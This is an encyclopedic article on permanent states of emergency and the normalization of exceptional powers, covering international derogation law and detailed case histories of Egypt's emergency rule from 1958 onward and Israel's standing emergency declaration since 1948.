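# Permanent states of emergency and the normalization of exceptional powers

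## What an emergency power is and when an emergency counts as permanent

A state of emergency is a legal condition in which a government may use powers that ordinary law denies it. The government or parliament usually declares it formally. The exceptional powers include detention without trial, special courts, rule by decree and the freezing of property. Governments justify these powers as temporary measures that last as long as a war, revolt or epidemic, after which ordinary law returns.

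*Separating Normalcy from Emergency* (2011), by the legal scholar Alan Greene, lists several emergencies that lasted for decades. Syria's ran from March 1963 to April 2011. Ireland declared one when the Second World War broke out in 1939 and kept it until 1976. The day after ending it, Ireland declared another over the violence in Northern Ireland and kept that one until 1995.

A permanent emergency is one that a government has renewed for so long, or defined in such open-ended terms, that no foreseeable event would end it. Such an emergency can still end, as the Syrian and Irish ones did. Normalization is the wider process by which exceptional powers become routine, either because governments keep renewing them or because a parliament writes them into ordinary law.

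### The norm and the exception

A declaration of emergency changes what officials may lawfully do. Police who hold a suspect must normally bring him before a judge within a set time, but under a declaration a minister's order may be enough to detain him. Lawyers call this administrative detention, meaning detention by executive order without charge or trial.

The word "emergency" covers both a crisis and the state's response to it, and Greene distinguishes the two. A crisis counts as an emergency only if it is extreme in magnitude and urgency and ordinary means cannot cope with it. The response frees the state from constraints that normally bind a liberal democracy, chiefly human rights, the separation of powers and the rule of law.

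This rests on a model of norm and exception. Gross (2020), in *Emergency's Challenges*, describes emergency powers in this model as a bridge between normality before the crisis and normality after it. They should last fairly briefly and leave no substantial permanent effects. Their justification depends on the return to normality. Hardly anyone defends detention without trial as a good permanent law. The usual argument is that a state may suspend part of its legal order to save that order from mortal danger, and that people can tolerate harsh measures because the measures will lapse. Greene, citing Nicole Questiaux's 1982 study for the United Nations, says that an emergency should be "self-destructive" because its goal is to restore the conditions that make it unnecessary. Without that return, he writes, an emergency response merely alters what is normal. A government would then have to defend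 the change on its merits, as it would any other law.

Gross doubts that practice fits the model. He and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin hold that a clear line between normal times and emergencies often cannot be maintained, so safeguards that depend on it may fail. Agamben's thesis that the exception has become the rule goes further. Greene draws on much the same history but concludes that governments and courts should start keeping to the line properly, which they have never done.

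Writers on emergency powers often trace the model to the Roman Republic. In a grave crisis a consul, on the Senate's advice, named a dictator to carry out a particular task. The consul normally chose someone other than himself, so the official who appointed a dictator did not usually gain the extra powers. The dictator stepped down when he finished the task, or after six months at most, and could not stay on by claiming that the danger continued. This limit failed in the Republic's last decades, when Sulla took the office without a fixed term and Caesar took it for life.

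### Article 4 and the duty to return to normal

The modern counterpart in international law is derogation, a state's formal suspension of some of its human-rights treaty duties during an emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, sets the conditions for derogation. *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) is the standard guide to Article 4. It gives the interpretation of the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty.

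A state may derogate only if a public emergency threatens the life of the nation and the state has officially proclaimed a state of emergency. Not every disturbance or catastrophe qualifies, and even a war does so only to the extent that it threatens the nation's life. The measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. The Committee applies this test to how long the emergency lasts, where it applies and what it covers, and it expects a separate justification for each measure, even when the declaration is sound. Measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, or breach the state's other international obligations.

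The state must also notify the other parties at once, through the UN Secretary-General, naming the provisions it has suspended and its reasons. It must notify them again if it extends the emergency and when the derogation ends. These notices should give outsiders a record of every renewal, but the Committee complained that many were perfunctory and that some states sent none, so it sometimes learned of an emergency only by chance while reviewing a state's report.

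Some rights stay in force throughout. Article 4 protects the following from any derogation:

- the right to life
- the ban on torture and cruel treatment
- the ban on slavery and servitude
- the ban on imprisonment for failing to meet a contractual obligation
- the rule against retroactive criminal law
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

The Committee has extended this list, and it refers states to other work on the rights that hold in all circumstances, including Leandro Despouy's 1997 report on states of emergency for a UN sub-commission. It holds that no emergency can justify hostage-taking or unacknowledged detention, and that even then only a court may convict a person of a crime. Detainees must also keep the right to have a court decide without delay whether their detention is lawful. In a long emergency, this court review may be the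 only regular check from outside the government on whether a power is still needed.

The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that derogating measures "must be of an exceptional and temporary nature" and that restoring normality must be the state's predominant objective, but it set no maximum duration. In an earlier comment, from 1981, it had been more exact about the end point, allowing measures to last only as long as the threat to the life of the nation. This is looser than the Roman limit of six months, which applied whether or not the threat had passed. Under the 1981 standard, measures can continue until the threat ends, and in most countries the government is the first to judge whether it has.

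### Whether an emergency has to be temporary

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar clause, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces. In February 2009, the court had to decide whether an emergency must be temporary.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* arose from Britain's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A new act let the government detain foreign nationals whom it suspected of international terrorism but could not deport because they risked torture or other ill-treatment abroad. The detention had no fixed end, and to allow it the government derogated from the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. Eleven men, some of whom had spent more than three years in high-security conditions, complained to the Court. They argued, among other things, that Britain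 had faced no public emergency in the Convention's sense because the situation was not temporary.

The judges rejected that argument. They acknowledged the UN Committee's phrase but observed that their own case law had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary. They cited Northern Ireland as evidence that one could continue for many years. They held that duration might still affect whether a measure was proportionate. They also declined to call the British measures invalid for not being temporary, since the government had introduced them straight after the attacks and Parliament had reviewed them every year. Nine of the eleven men still won their claim about the detention because the judges, like the House of Lords before them, found the scheme disproportionate and discriminatory. It applied only to foreigners, although British citizens posed a threat too.

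Article 15 sets two tests: whether an emergency exists, and whether the measures are proportionate to it. Greene argues that the Strasbourg judges defer so heavily to governments on the first test that it has become a formality, and that by no longer requiring emergencies to be temporary, they abolished the concept that justifies a state of emergency. Only proportionality remains, which judges also apply to restrictions on rights in ordinary times. A derogation clause should both empower the state and protect everyone else, and on Greene's account the protection has gone. Wallace (2020), in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, likewise accuses the Court of condoning the erosion of the distinction between normality and emergency.

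The judges' position can be defended. The London bombings of July 2005 bore out the fear of an attack, and a court that ended an emergency merely because it had gone on too long would be ignoring whether the danger remained. The judges also differ less from the UN Committee than it appears, because a rule that measures may last as long as the threat would also permit them to last for decades. Greene's central objection still seems right, because proportionality concerns the fit between a measure and a threat. If the threat is steady and the measures fit it, the answer can be the same every year without anyone asking whether the country is still in an exceptional situation. *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022), a European Court of Human Rights factsheet that does not bind the judges, nonetheless describes derogation as "temporary, limited and supervised".

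According to Wallace, Greene (2018) argues in *Permanent States of Emergency and the Rule of Law* that perpetual emergencies have been common across the world since the start of the twentieth century. Wallace's own list of all 45 derogations from the Convention up to September 2020 allows a partial check for Europe. They lasted 1,437 days on average, or about four years, but a few very long cases pull that average up. The longest, Britain's first for Northern Ireland, ran for 11,025 days, from 1954 to 1984. Half of the 42 finished derogations lasted about nineteen months or less, and a handful ended within three weeks. The norm-and-exception model therefore describes many emergencies fairly well but fails badly for a substantial minority.

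### Three forms of permanence

The most visible form of permanent emergency is repeated renewal, which leaves a public record of the declaration and often of a vote. The law sets a term and the authorities keep extending it, or it sets no term and nobody revokes the declaration. Temporary statutes can also become permanent this way, even if they contain a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gross thinks such clauses do little more than slow the process down.

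When emergency powers are transferred into ordinary law, the emergency may officially end on schedule while the powers remain. The US Congress used both transfer and renewal for the Patriot Act, which it passed after the attacks of September 2001. By Greene's count, 16 of the Act's provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005; Congress made 14 of them permanent and kept renewing the rest. Transfer is harder to reverse than renewal because opponents have to win a repeal and can no longer wait for the power to lapse.

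The third form is the use of emergency powers without any declaration, which Gross calls a de facto emergency. In Turkey, for example, the government lifted the state of emergency in the Kurdish southeast in 2002, but from 2007 the army set up "temporary security zones" there under a law from the military regime of 1981. Emre Turkut's *On 9/11 and three natures of a permanent state of emergency* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes the result as something close to martial law, with curfews and bans on entry.

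The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more disputed example. Estonia derogated from seven Convention rights, including the right to liberty, although it never ordered people to stay at home. England did order people to stay at home unless they had a reasonable excuse, but the United Kingdom did not derogate. Greene (2020) argued that the pandemic was close to an ideal case for derogation and that failing to use Article 15 risked making exceptional powers normal. Wallace notes that a British parliamentary committee thought necessary and proportionate measures should need no derogation. General Comment 29 partly supports that view, because the UN experts thought ordinary restrictions on movement and assembly would generally be enough in a natural catastrophe. England's lockdown rules did end, so Greene's worry now applies mainly to the right to liberty. If confining people to their homes does not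 count as depriving them of liberty, a later government can do it again without declaring an emergency.

These forms often occur together. Gross describes "complex" emergencies, in which governments keep adding rules, each meant to regularise the one before, until it is hard to tell which powers depend on the declaration and which would remain without it.

### Four questions to ask of any emergency

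Gross observes that nobody can fully define an emergency in advance, so the decision to declare one often falls to the executive, which also gains the powers. A parliamentary vote on renewal is a check only if members might vote no, and Gross finds that parliaments often approve renewals automatically.

How long an emergency can last depends partly on the threat the government names. It is much harder to tell when terrorism has stopped than when an invading army has left. Britain told the Council of Europe in 2001 that the terrorist threat was "a continuing one", and France wrote in 2015 that its own was "of a lasting nature". A government can use a threat described in this way to justify an emergency of almost any length.

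An emergency is permanent, even in its first year, if the government cannot name an event that would end it, such as a peace treaty or a fall in infections below a stated number. Johnson, in *Permanent Emergency*, a post for a student-edited law journal, calls the lack of such an event the "exit problem" and says that people who draft constitutions take care over how an emergency begins but give much less thought to how it must end.

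## Egypt from 1981 to 2012 and after

Hosni Mubarak governed Egypt under a state of emergency for his entire presidency, from October 1981 until an uprising forced him out in February 2011. The emergency continued for more than fifteen months after he left office. Its legal basis was Law 162, which President Gamal Abdel Nasser issued in September 1958 and which remains law in amended form. In *Endless Emergency* (2007), the main academic account, the legal scholar Sadiq Reza argues that Egypt's rulers used emergency powers to consolidate and keep political power, and that these powers were no longer exceptional by the time he wrote.

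### The powers in Law 162

Under Law 162, the president declares and ends a state of emergency. The president can declare one when war, the threat of war, internal disturbances, disasters or epidemics endanger security or public order. ICNL's *Law No. (162) of the Year 1958 Concerning the State of Emergency* (1958), an English translation of an older version of the statute, requires the decree to state the cause, area and starting date, but not an end date. The 1971 constitution did require a fixed period and parliament's consent to any extension, but it set no maximum.

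Once an emergency is in force, Article 3 lets the president exercise a list of powers by written or spoken order. The original text allowed him to arrest and detain anyone he suspected or thought dangerous to security and public order, and to authorise searches of people and buildings without following the code of criminal procedure. He may also forbid people to meet, to move about, or to live in or pass through particular places. He may monitor private letters, censor newspapers and other publications before they appear, and close the presses that print them. Other listed powers cover shop hours, weapons permits, the seizure of companies, the evacuation of whole districts and compulsory labour. The president may add further powers, provided he puts them before parliament at its next meeting.

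Presidents delegated the power to order detentions to the interior minister, as the Egyptian judge Yussef Auf explains in *The state of emergency in Egypt* (2018), and successive governments used it to arrest thousands of people. This was administrative detention, and the ministry did not have to show its evidence to anyone. Under the older text of the law, a detainee could complain to a court only after six months, and a release order took effect only if the president ratified it. A 1982 amendment cut the wait to 30 days.

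Even then the review did little, because the ministry routinely ignored court orders to release people, according to Human Rights Watch (2012). It treated prosecutors' orders the same way. In April 2008 the police detained scores of people over a planned textile strike and food-price protests in the delta city of Mahalla. A week later the prosecutor-general ordered the release of 20 of them, and the ministry used the emergency law to arrest them again, according to news reports cited by Human Rights Watch (2008).

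Law 162 also provides for Emergency State Security Courts. They sit as special divisions of the ordinary courts, with one judge for lesser offences and three appeal-court judges for serious crimes. They try people who break the president's emergency orders, and the president or his delegate may also refer offences under ordinary law to them. The president appoints the judges after consulting the justice minister. He may add army officers to the bench or, for certain areas or cases, appoint only officers.

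Nobody can appeal against the emergency courts' verdicts, which become final only when the president confirms them. Before confirming a verdict, he may reduce or cancel the sentence, shelve the case, or order a new trial before different judges. He must confirm an acquittal only if it comes from that second trial, so he can have a defendant who was acquitted at the first trial retried on the same charge. Under Article 19, which became important later, the courts keep pending cases after the emergency ends.

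### Renewals from 1967 to 2008

Egypt first applied Law 162 in June 1967, during its war with Israel. The emergency continued through the 1973 war and past the March 1979 peace treaty between the two countries, until President Anwar Sadat lifted it in May 1980. That same month, a new law established a Supreme State Security Court that did not require a declared state of emergency. According to Human Rights Watch's *The State of Emergency and the Supreme State Security Court*, two military judges could join the court's three civilian judges, and defendants could appeal only on points of law.

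Egypt's break from emergency rule lasted less than eighteen months. Islamist soldiers shot Sadat dead at a military parade on 6 October 1981, and the authorities declared a new emergency at once. A president's assassination by members of his own army would meet most definitions of an emergency, but the repeated renewals that followed are harder to justify. The extension of May 2000 ran for three years, and those of 2006, 2008 and 2010 for two years each.

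During his 2005 election campaign Mubarak promised to replace the emergency law with new counterterrorism legislation. This set a condition for ending the emergency, which most governments don't do, but his own government controlled the drafting of the bill. The government renewed the emergency in May 2006. In December 2007 the drafting committee told Human Rights Watch that the bill was nearly complete. Five months later Prime Minister Ahmed Nazif told parliament that there had been no time to prepare it and that ordinary laws were "not sufficient to resist terrorism". Parliament passed another two-year extension on 26 May 2008 with little debate.

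Official bodies also objected. Six days before the vote, Egypt's National Council for Human Rights had said that "nothing any longer justifies the extension", since the country was stable. The UN Human Rights Committee had asked Egypt in 2002 to lift what it called a permanent state of emergency. In December 2008 an Egyptian administrative court refused to hear a challenge to the extension because it considered the decision an act of sovereignty, a political decision that judges do not review. Parliament, where Mubarak's party had a large majority, was therefore the only body that could have stopped a renewal.

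The best-known detention figure dates from this renewal, when Human Rights Watch reported in May 2008 that about 5,000 people were in long-term detention without charge or trial, some for more than a decade. Human Rights Watch attributed the number to Egyptian defence lawyers and human rights groups, though later writers often credit the organisation itself. The figure is best read as an informed guess, because the government did not have to account publicly for its detainees.

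### The trial of the Muslim Brotherhood leaders

A civilian court dismissed all the criminal charges against Khairat al-Shatir, deputy leader of the Muslim Brotherhood, and 15 other senior members of the Islamist movement, which was the main opposition to Mubarak. JURIST's *Egypt’s extension of emergency law means continued rights violations* (2008), a commentary on a legal news site, gives 17 as the number cleared. In an ordinary legal system, the defendants would have gone free or the prosecution would have appealed.

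Within days Mubarak, acting as commander-in-chief of the armed forces, transferred their cases and those of 24 other people to a military tribunal. Both accounts date the transfer to February 2006, but the correct date is almost certainly February 2007, because the police arrested al-Shatir in December 2006.

Law 162 provides only for transfers to the emergency courts. The power to send cases to military courts came from the military justice code of 1966, which let the president refer any crime to them while an emergency was in force. Mubarak's government had been trying political activists in military courts since 1992, including some who had taken no part in violence. Renewing the state of emergency therefore preserved both Law 162 and the powers in other statutes that depended on an emergency.

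On 15 April 2008 the tribunal sentenced al-Shatir and 24 others to prison terms of up to ten years and acquitted the remaining fifteen. The civilian court had done its job properly, but this made no difference to al-Shatir because the president could choose a second court after the first had ruled against him. A president with that power has little to fear from independent judges. The government could still point out that the military judges had weighed the evidence and cleared more than a third of the defendants.

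In March 2007, after a hastily arranged referendum, the government also put the transfer power into the constitution. The president could now send terrorism cases to military courts whether or not an emergency was in force, and the police could search and arrest in such cases without the usual constitutional protections. JURIST's *The Last Extension of Emergency Law in Egypt?* (2008) describes this as more worrying in the long term than the packing of the Supreme Constitutional Court in 2001, which had already made it harder for rights groups to challenge legislation. Ordinary legislation could no longer repeal the power, and the court had little ability to strike it down. The clause ceased to apply in 2011, along with the rest of Mubarak's constitution.

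### Why the emergency lapsed in May 2012

Mubarak last renewed the state of emergency in May 2010, for two years, with a promise to use the emergency law only against terrorism and drug crime. Human Rights Watch called the limit meaningless. Officials did not have to prove anything to a judge, so they could describe a detainee however they liked, or not at all.

Police arrested Gamal Amin, 55, in December 2011 for possessing beer, according to his son, although that is not a crime in Egypt. The local prosecutor ordered his release the same day, but six days later the interior ministry issued an emergency detention order, and he was still in prison the following May. Alkarama, a human rights organisation that worked with Human Rights Watch on the detentions, documented another such case from the same week.

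The protesters of January 2011 had made ending the emergency one of their main demands, but the generals who took over from Mubarak kept it in force. Prosecutors sent at least six new cases to the emergency courts in 2011 and 2012. In January 2012 the military ruler, Field Marshal Hussein Tantawi, announced that the law would now apply only to "thuggery", a category about as loosely defined as Mubarak's had been. In March the generals cited the emergency law to appoint judges to the state security office for another year. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that they meant to keep the emergency, or at least its courts.

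The state of emergency lapsed on 31 May 2012, the date set in Mubarak's decree, between the two rounds of a presidential election. The Muslim Brotherhood's party was the largest in the elected parliament, and many members of parliament had been detained under the emergency law. Parliament's human rights committee had called for an end to the emergency on 17 May, and Mohamed Morsi, the party's presidential candidate, had declared two days before the expiry that existing laws were sufficient. The interim constitution of March 2011 had also made renewal much harder by requiring a referendum. The emergency could now end without a repeal or a vote. For the first time in thirty years, those who wanted it to continue had to act, and they did not try. The ruling generals acknowledged the lapse and promised to keep order.

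Human Rights Watch and Alkarama knew of at least 188 people in emergency detention in May 2012, and JURIST's *Egypt state-of-emergency law expires* (2012) noted that the end of the emergency would not free them. That number is far below the earlier 5,000, but the two are not strictly comparable, because the 5,000 is an estimate of everyone in detention and the 188 counts only documented cases. The emergency courts also kept at least eight cases under Article 19, including the trials of 48 people over deadly violence at a Cairo church and 76 people over an attack on the Israeli embassy. Defence lawyers in at least three cases argued that Article 19 was unconstitutional, and the judges referred the question to the Supreme Constitutional Court.

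Law 162 also survived. Auf sees no harm in that, since any country may need such a law for a disaster or a serious breakdown of order. But it meant that a single decree could restore the emergency powers.

On 2 June 2013 the Supreme Constitutional Court struck down the most important power on the list, the part of Article 3 that allowed arrests, detention and searches outside the code of criminal procedure. It held that an emergency law must comply with the constitution like any other law. The case had begun in April 1993, and no emergency was in force when the court decided it twenty years later. Auf points out that every detention order of those two decades had rested on an unconstitutional text.

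### The three-month limit and how the government got round it

Egypt went more than fourteen months without emergency rule, apart from 30 days in the Suez Canal cities in early 2013. The army removed Morsi from the presidency that July. On 14 August the security forces broke up his supporters' sit-in at Rabaa square in Cairo, and the interim authorities declared an emergency that lasted about three months.

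The constitution of January 2014 was meant to prevent a return to permanent emergency rule. Under Article 154, the president must submit a declaration of emergency to parliament within seven days, and a majority must approve it. The state of emergency may last at most three months, and parliament may extend it only once, for another three months, by a two-thirds vote. On paper, these limits are among the stricter ones anywhere and far stricter than the international rules.

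Northern Sinai was the first place where President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government kept a state of emergency in force beyond the constitution's six-month limit. It declared the emergency in October 2014, after militants killed 33 soldiers and police officers, and kept it in place until April 2017. After bombers attacked churches in Tanta and Alexandria, Sisi declared a nationwide emergency on 10 April 2017. Parliament extended it in July, and it expired on 10 October, as the constitution required. Sisi signed a new declaration the same day, and it took effect on 13 October.

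The Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy's *How a State of Emergency Became Egypt’s New Normal* calls the new declaration of emergency a clear violation of the spirit of the constitution and arguably of its letter. Its best evidence is a decree of 8 October, two days before the old emergency ran out, which assigned new cases to the emergency courts. The government would have had little reason to revive those courts unless it already planned another emergency. Salah Fawzi, who had served on a committee that worked on the 2014 constitution, defended the new declaration by arguing that the security threats still existed. Auf accepts that the constitution's wording leaves a loophole, since it forbids a second extension but not a fresh declaration, and requires no minimum gap between one emergency and the next.

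Auf is probably right about the wording, but Fawzi's defence would leave the limit with no purpose. A time limit matters only when the government believes the threat continues, because otherwise the government would have no reason to prolong the emergency. The manoeuvre also lowered the number of votes the government needed, since a new declaration takes a simple majority, whereas a second extension would have been impossible. This hardly mattered in practice, because parliament approved Sisi's emergency decrees unanimously.

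Until October 2021, the government repeatedly let a six-month emergency expire, waited a day or two and declared another. Emergency rule lasted eighteen three-month periods, or four and a half years in total, although the constitution limited a state of emergency to six months.

A law of April 2017 also rebuilt the detention power that the judges had struck down. It let the police detain anyone who showed signs of having committed an offence, and search the person's home, without first obtaining a warrant. They had to tell a prosecutor within 24 hours and could then hold the person for up to seven days. An emergency court could detain a person it considered dangerous for a month at a time, renewable at the prosecutor's request. This improved on detention by a minister's order alone, because a prosecutor and a judge now took part, although the judge sat in an emergency court. In May 2020,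 during the COVID-19 pandemic, parliament added eighteen powers to Article 3 of the emergency law and allowed the president to have military prosecutors conduct preliminary investigations of offences under that law.

The emergency courts' jurisdiction extended well beyond terrorism. The prime minister's list of October 2017 covered offences under the laws on protest, public assembly, weapons and places of worship, as well as breaches of price controls. It also included a 2011 law against disruptive strikes, which applied only during a state of emergency and so had gone dormant in 2012.

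The danger was real. In November 2017 attackers killed more than 300 people at a mosque in northern Sinai. Attacks became more frequent and more deadly while the exceptional laws were in force, and Auf argues that this shows the laws had failed. The increase is not quite proof, since nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the laws. The list of offences is stronger evidence against the government, because shopkeepers who broke the pricing rules could be tried in a special court, and it is hard to see why fighting militants in Sinai required that.

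### Emergency powers in ordinary law

Sisi ended the emergency on 25 October 2021, saying that the country had become secure and stable. Article 19 still applied, as it had in 2012. In December 2021, almost two months after the emergency ended, an emergency court sentenced the activist Alaa Abd el-Fattah to five years in prison.

By the time the state of emergency ended in 2021, the government could do much of what it wanted without declaring one, because it had spent seven years moving powers into other statutes. France and Britain also transferred emergency powers into ordinary law. In October 2014 Sisi issued Law 136, which sent crimes against civilian public facilities to the military courts. Auf considers this an unconstitutional extension of their jurisdiction, since the constitution allowed military trials of civilians only for attacks on military establishments. The law was to last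 two years, but parliament extended it for five more in 2016 and made the arrangement permanent within days of the end of the emergency in 2021. In the same few days, parliament gave the president a standing power to impose counterterrorism measures, including local curfews, and made it a crime to gather information about the armed forces without their permission.

The Anti-Terrorism Law of 2015, Law 94, defines terrorism broadly enough to include disturbing public order and harming national unity. Article 8 exempts officials from criminal liability for force they use to carry out their duties or to protect themselves from imminent danger, so long as the force is necessary and sufficient. Journalists can face heavy fines for publishing an account of a terrorist attack that contradicts the defence ministry's. Mubarak had promised in 2005 that a counterterrorism law would replace the state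 of emergency. Instead, the government used the 2015 law alongside a state of emergency for more than four years and kept the law in force after the emergency ended.

The other statute, Law 8, sets up official lists of terrorists. The Rio Times' *Cairo Court Lists 35 Groups as Terrorist* (2026) reports that a Cairo criminal court used it on 10 November 2026 to list 35 Muslim organisations, many based in Europe, and 36 individuals for five years. Listing freezes a person's assets and can lead to the loss of their passport and any public post. Law 162 let the president seize property by decree during an emergency. The authorities can use Law 8 without an emergency, but they need a court's decision, which is a real safeguard if the judges are independent.

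No new nationwide emergency seems to have followed the one that ended in 2021. The authorities now rely mainly on pretrial detention. According to Human Rights Watch's *Egypt* (2026), trials began in May 2025 for some 6,000 people whom state security prosecutors had accused in terrorism cases, and more than half had already spent months or years in custody. The number is close to the 5,000 detainees of 2008, but those detainees were held without charge or any prospect of trial, whereas the 2025 defendants faced charges in court. Prosecutors release some suspects after periodic reviews. They freed 28 on 22 February 2026, as the news site Sada El-Balad's *نيابة أمن الدولة العليا تفرج عن 28 من المحبوسين احتياطيا* (2026) reports.

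Egypt's new code of criminal procedure, adopted in 2025, would limit such detention. Sada El-Balad's *قانون الإجراءات الجنائية الجديد* gives the maximum as four months for minor offences, twelve for serious crimes and eighteen where the penalty is life imprisonment or death. The code was due to take effect on 1 October 2026. On 30 September Sisi postponed it to October 2027, and the courts will keep using the 1950 code until then. An official memorandum, summarised in Elmogaz's *السيسي يصدق على تأجيل تطبيق قانون الإجراءات الجنائية إلى أكتوبر 2027* (2026), attributes the delay to unfinished electronic systems and the need to train staff.

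## Israel since 1948

Israel has been under a declared state of emergency for its entire existence. Its first legislature, the Provisional State Council, declared it in May 1948, within days of independence, while the armies of neighbouring Arab states were invading. Every parliament since has kept it in force. The emergency has lasted more than twice as long as Mubarak's in Egypt, although Israel has had competitive elections, frequent changes of government and courts that rule against ministers.

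### The declaration and its yearly renewal

The 1948 declaration rested on section 9 of the Law and Administration Ordinance, one of the new state's first statutes. While an emergency was in force, ministers could make emergency regulations, which had the force of law without needing a vote in parliament. These could cover whatever ministers thought expedient for defence, public security, supplies and essential services. Each regulation expired after three months unless the legislature extended it, but the declaration had no end date.

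In 1992 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, moved emergency powers into Basic Law: The Government and set a time limit. Israel has no single written constitution, and its Basic Laws serve in place of one. Under section 38 of the current version, passed in 2001, the Knesset may declare a state of emergency for up to a year if it finds that one exists. It may revoke the declaration at any time, and it may issue a new one each time the old one expires. In *Association for Civil Rights in Israel v. The Knesset*, the Supreme Court's main judgment on the emergency, Justice Elyakim Rubinstein wrote that the one-year limit "expresses hope" while allowing extensions "in recognition of reality".

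An urgent new declaration needs more support than the renewal of an old one. If the Knesset cannot meet in time, the government may declare an emergency, but the declaration lapses after seven days unless a majority of all Knesset members, at least 61, approve it. Section 38 sets no such threshold for the yearly declaration, so a majority of those voting is enough.

Section 39 restricts emergency regulations. The government can use them to change or suspend almost any law and to impose taxes, but it must submit them to a Knesset committee as soon as possible, and they expire after three months unless the Knesset extends them by law. A regulation may not alter the Basic Law, block access to the courts, impose retroactive punishment or violate human dignity, and it may go only as far as the emergency warrants. The 1948 ordinance contained few of these restrictions. They apply only to emergency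 regulations, however, and much of what depends on the declaration of emergency is ordinary Knesset legislation.

### The 1945 regulations and the home-front situation

The 1948 declaration is separate from two other sets of emergency powers, though reports on Israel often confuse them. The older set is the Defence (Emergency) Regulations, which Britain issued in 1945 while governing Palestine under an international mandate. They cover arrest, deportation, confiscation of property, military courts and censorship, among other things. Israel absorbed them into its own law in 1948. Rubinstein pointed out that, despite their name, they rank as primary legislation and do not depend on any declaration. The military censor would therefore keep the same powers if the Knesset let the state of emergency lapse.

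Under the Civil Defence Law of 1951, the government or the defence minister can declare a "special situation on the home front" in all or part of the country when an attack on civilians is highly likely. According to *Operation Rising Lion*, a legal guide by Cohen and Lavi (2025) for the Israel Democracy Institute, a minister's declaration expires after 48 hours unless the government extends it. The Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee must then approve it within days. Senior officers can close schools, keep people out of an area and order civilians to stay in shelters. The declaration also gives civilians some protections. For example, employers may not dismiss workers who stay at home because the army has told them to.

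The defence minister declared a home-front situation around Gaza at 8 a.m. on 7 October 2023, during the Hamas attack, and extended it to the whole country later that day. The committee approved it on 12 October, but only for seven days. By June 2025 the government had reduced it to places near the Gaza border. The government wanted to keep it there until 10 July, but the committee allowed it only until 26 June. The minister declared it nationwide again on 13 June, when Israel attacked Iran.

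The minister declared another nationwide home-front situation on 28 February 2026, at the start of a joint Israeli and American campaign against Iran (Cohen and Lavi, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that the Knesset committee approved it until 12 March. The government then extended it to 26 March, according to *Israeli gov’t votes to extend nationwide emergency orders* by the Jewish news agency JNS, and later to 14 April. In October the government extended a home-front situation until 3 November, a week after a general election (Palestine News Network, 2026).

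Journalists often call this wartime measure simply a "state of emergency", as in JNS's headline *Israel extends state of emergency beyond Passover*, which confuses it with the 1948 declaration. Conversely, when the Knesset renewed that declaration in December 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Israel Extends National Emergency for One Year... Until December 25 Next Year* mistakenly traced the 76-year-old emergency to the Hamas attack of the previous year.

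The home-front situation fits the norm-and-exception model much better than the standing declaration does. It responds to a particular danger, can cover part of the country, and needs frequent approval from a committee that has sometimes granted less time than the government wanted. But related powers can outlast it. In April 2024 the Knesset passed a law allowing the government to ban foreign broadcasters that harmed state security, and the government used it against the Qatari network Al Jazeera. Daily Sabah's *Israel extends media law that banned Al Jazeera by 2 more years* reports that the law originally depended on the emergency declared at the start of the war, probably the home-front situation. The Knesset voted to end that emergency on 1 December 2025, and later that month extended the law to the end of 2027. The Times of Israel's *Knesset extends authorities’ power to ban broadcasts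 deemed harmful to security* adds that the authorities can close outlets, seize equipment and block satellite transmissions.

The government has also restricted rights without clearly relying on any of these powers. In June 2025 it reportedly told Israeli airlines not to fly citizens out of the country, because missiles could endanger crowds at the main airport. Cohen and Lavi doubted that the Civil Defence Law or the aviation laws allowed this. They thought the government needed at least an emergency regulation, and a statute if the ban lasted. If they are right, the government bypassed both the broad emergency powers available to it and the limits in section 39.

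### What depends on the declaration

The 1948 declaration allows the government to make emergency regulations and keeps in force statutes and orders that apply only while an emergency exists.

The most serious of these statutes is the Emergency Powers (Detention) Law of 1979, which governs administrative detention inside Israel. The defence minister can order a person's detention for up to six months and renew the order, subject to review by a senior judge. The law replaced the arrest and deportation powers in the 1945 regulations. It applies only during a declared state of emergency, but this is a weak safeguard because Israel's emergency has never ended. The restriction has mainly given the Knesset another reason to renew the declaration. The army holds most Palestinian administrative detainees from the West Bank under separate military orders, so ending the declaration would not free them.

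Israel also relied on the 1948 emergency when it joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. On 3 October 1991 it derogated under Article 4 from Article 9, which protects people from arbitrary detention. The government cited threats of war, armed attacks and terrorism in its notice, which Human Rights Watch has reproduced, and argued that the situation since May 1948 amounted to a public emergency in the Covenant's sense.

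According to Human Rights Watch (1998), the UN Human Rights Committee objected that Israel could hold people without trial for "long and apparently indefinite periods" and kept some as "bargaining chips" for negotiations. The Committee considered the practice incompatible with Articles 7 and 16, which cover ill-treatment and recognition before the law. States may not derogate from either article, so Israel could not answer this criticism by citing its derogation from Article 9.

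Many of the other dependent laws have little to do with defence. In 2006 the Justice Ministry was working to detach the Youth Labour Law and the Apprenticeship Law, both from 1953, from the state of emergency. The most heavily criticised of the dependent laws was the Commodities and Services (Control) Law of 1957. It lets ministers regulate goods and services by order, and governments have used it to send strikers in essential public services back to work. The judges had worried about this law for decades. In 1963 Deputy President Shimon Agranat urged ministers to use its "broad and drastic powers" sparingly and to leave matters unconnected with the emergency to ordinary legislation.

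Ministers used emergency regulations in much the same way. Between 1974 and 1982 they issued 204 of them on labour disputes and economic matters. In the early 1990s, Cohen and Lavi note, the government used them to house immigrants from the former Soviet Union quickly. The Supreme Court limited the use of emergency regulations in the late 1990s by holding that the government should not issue one when the Knesset could pass a law quickly and properly. Ministers then used these regulations less often.

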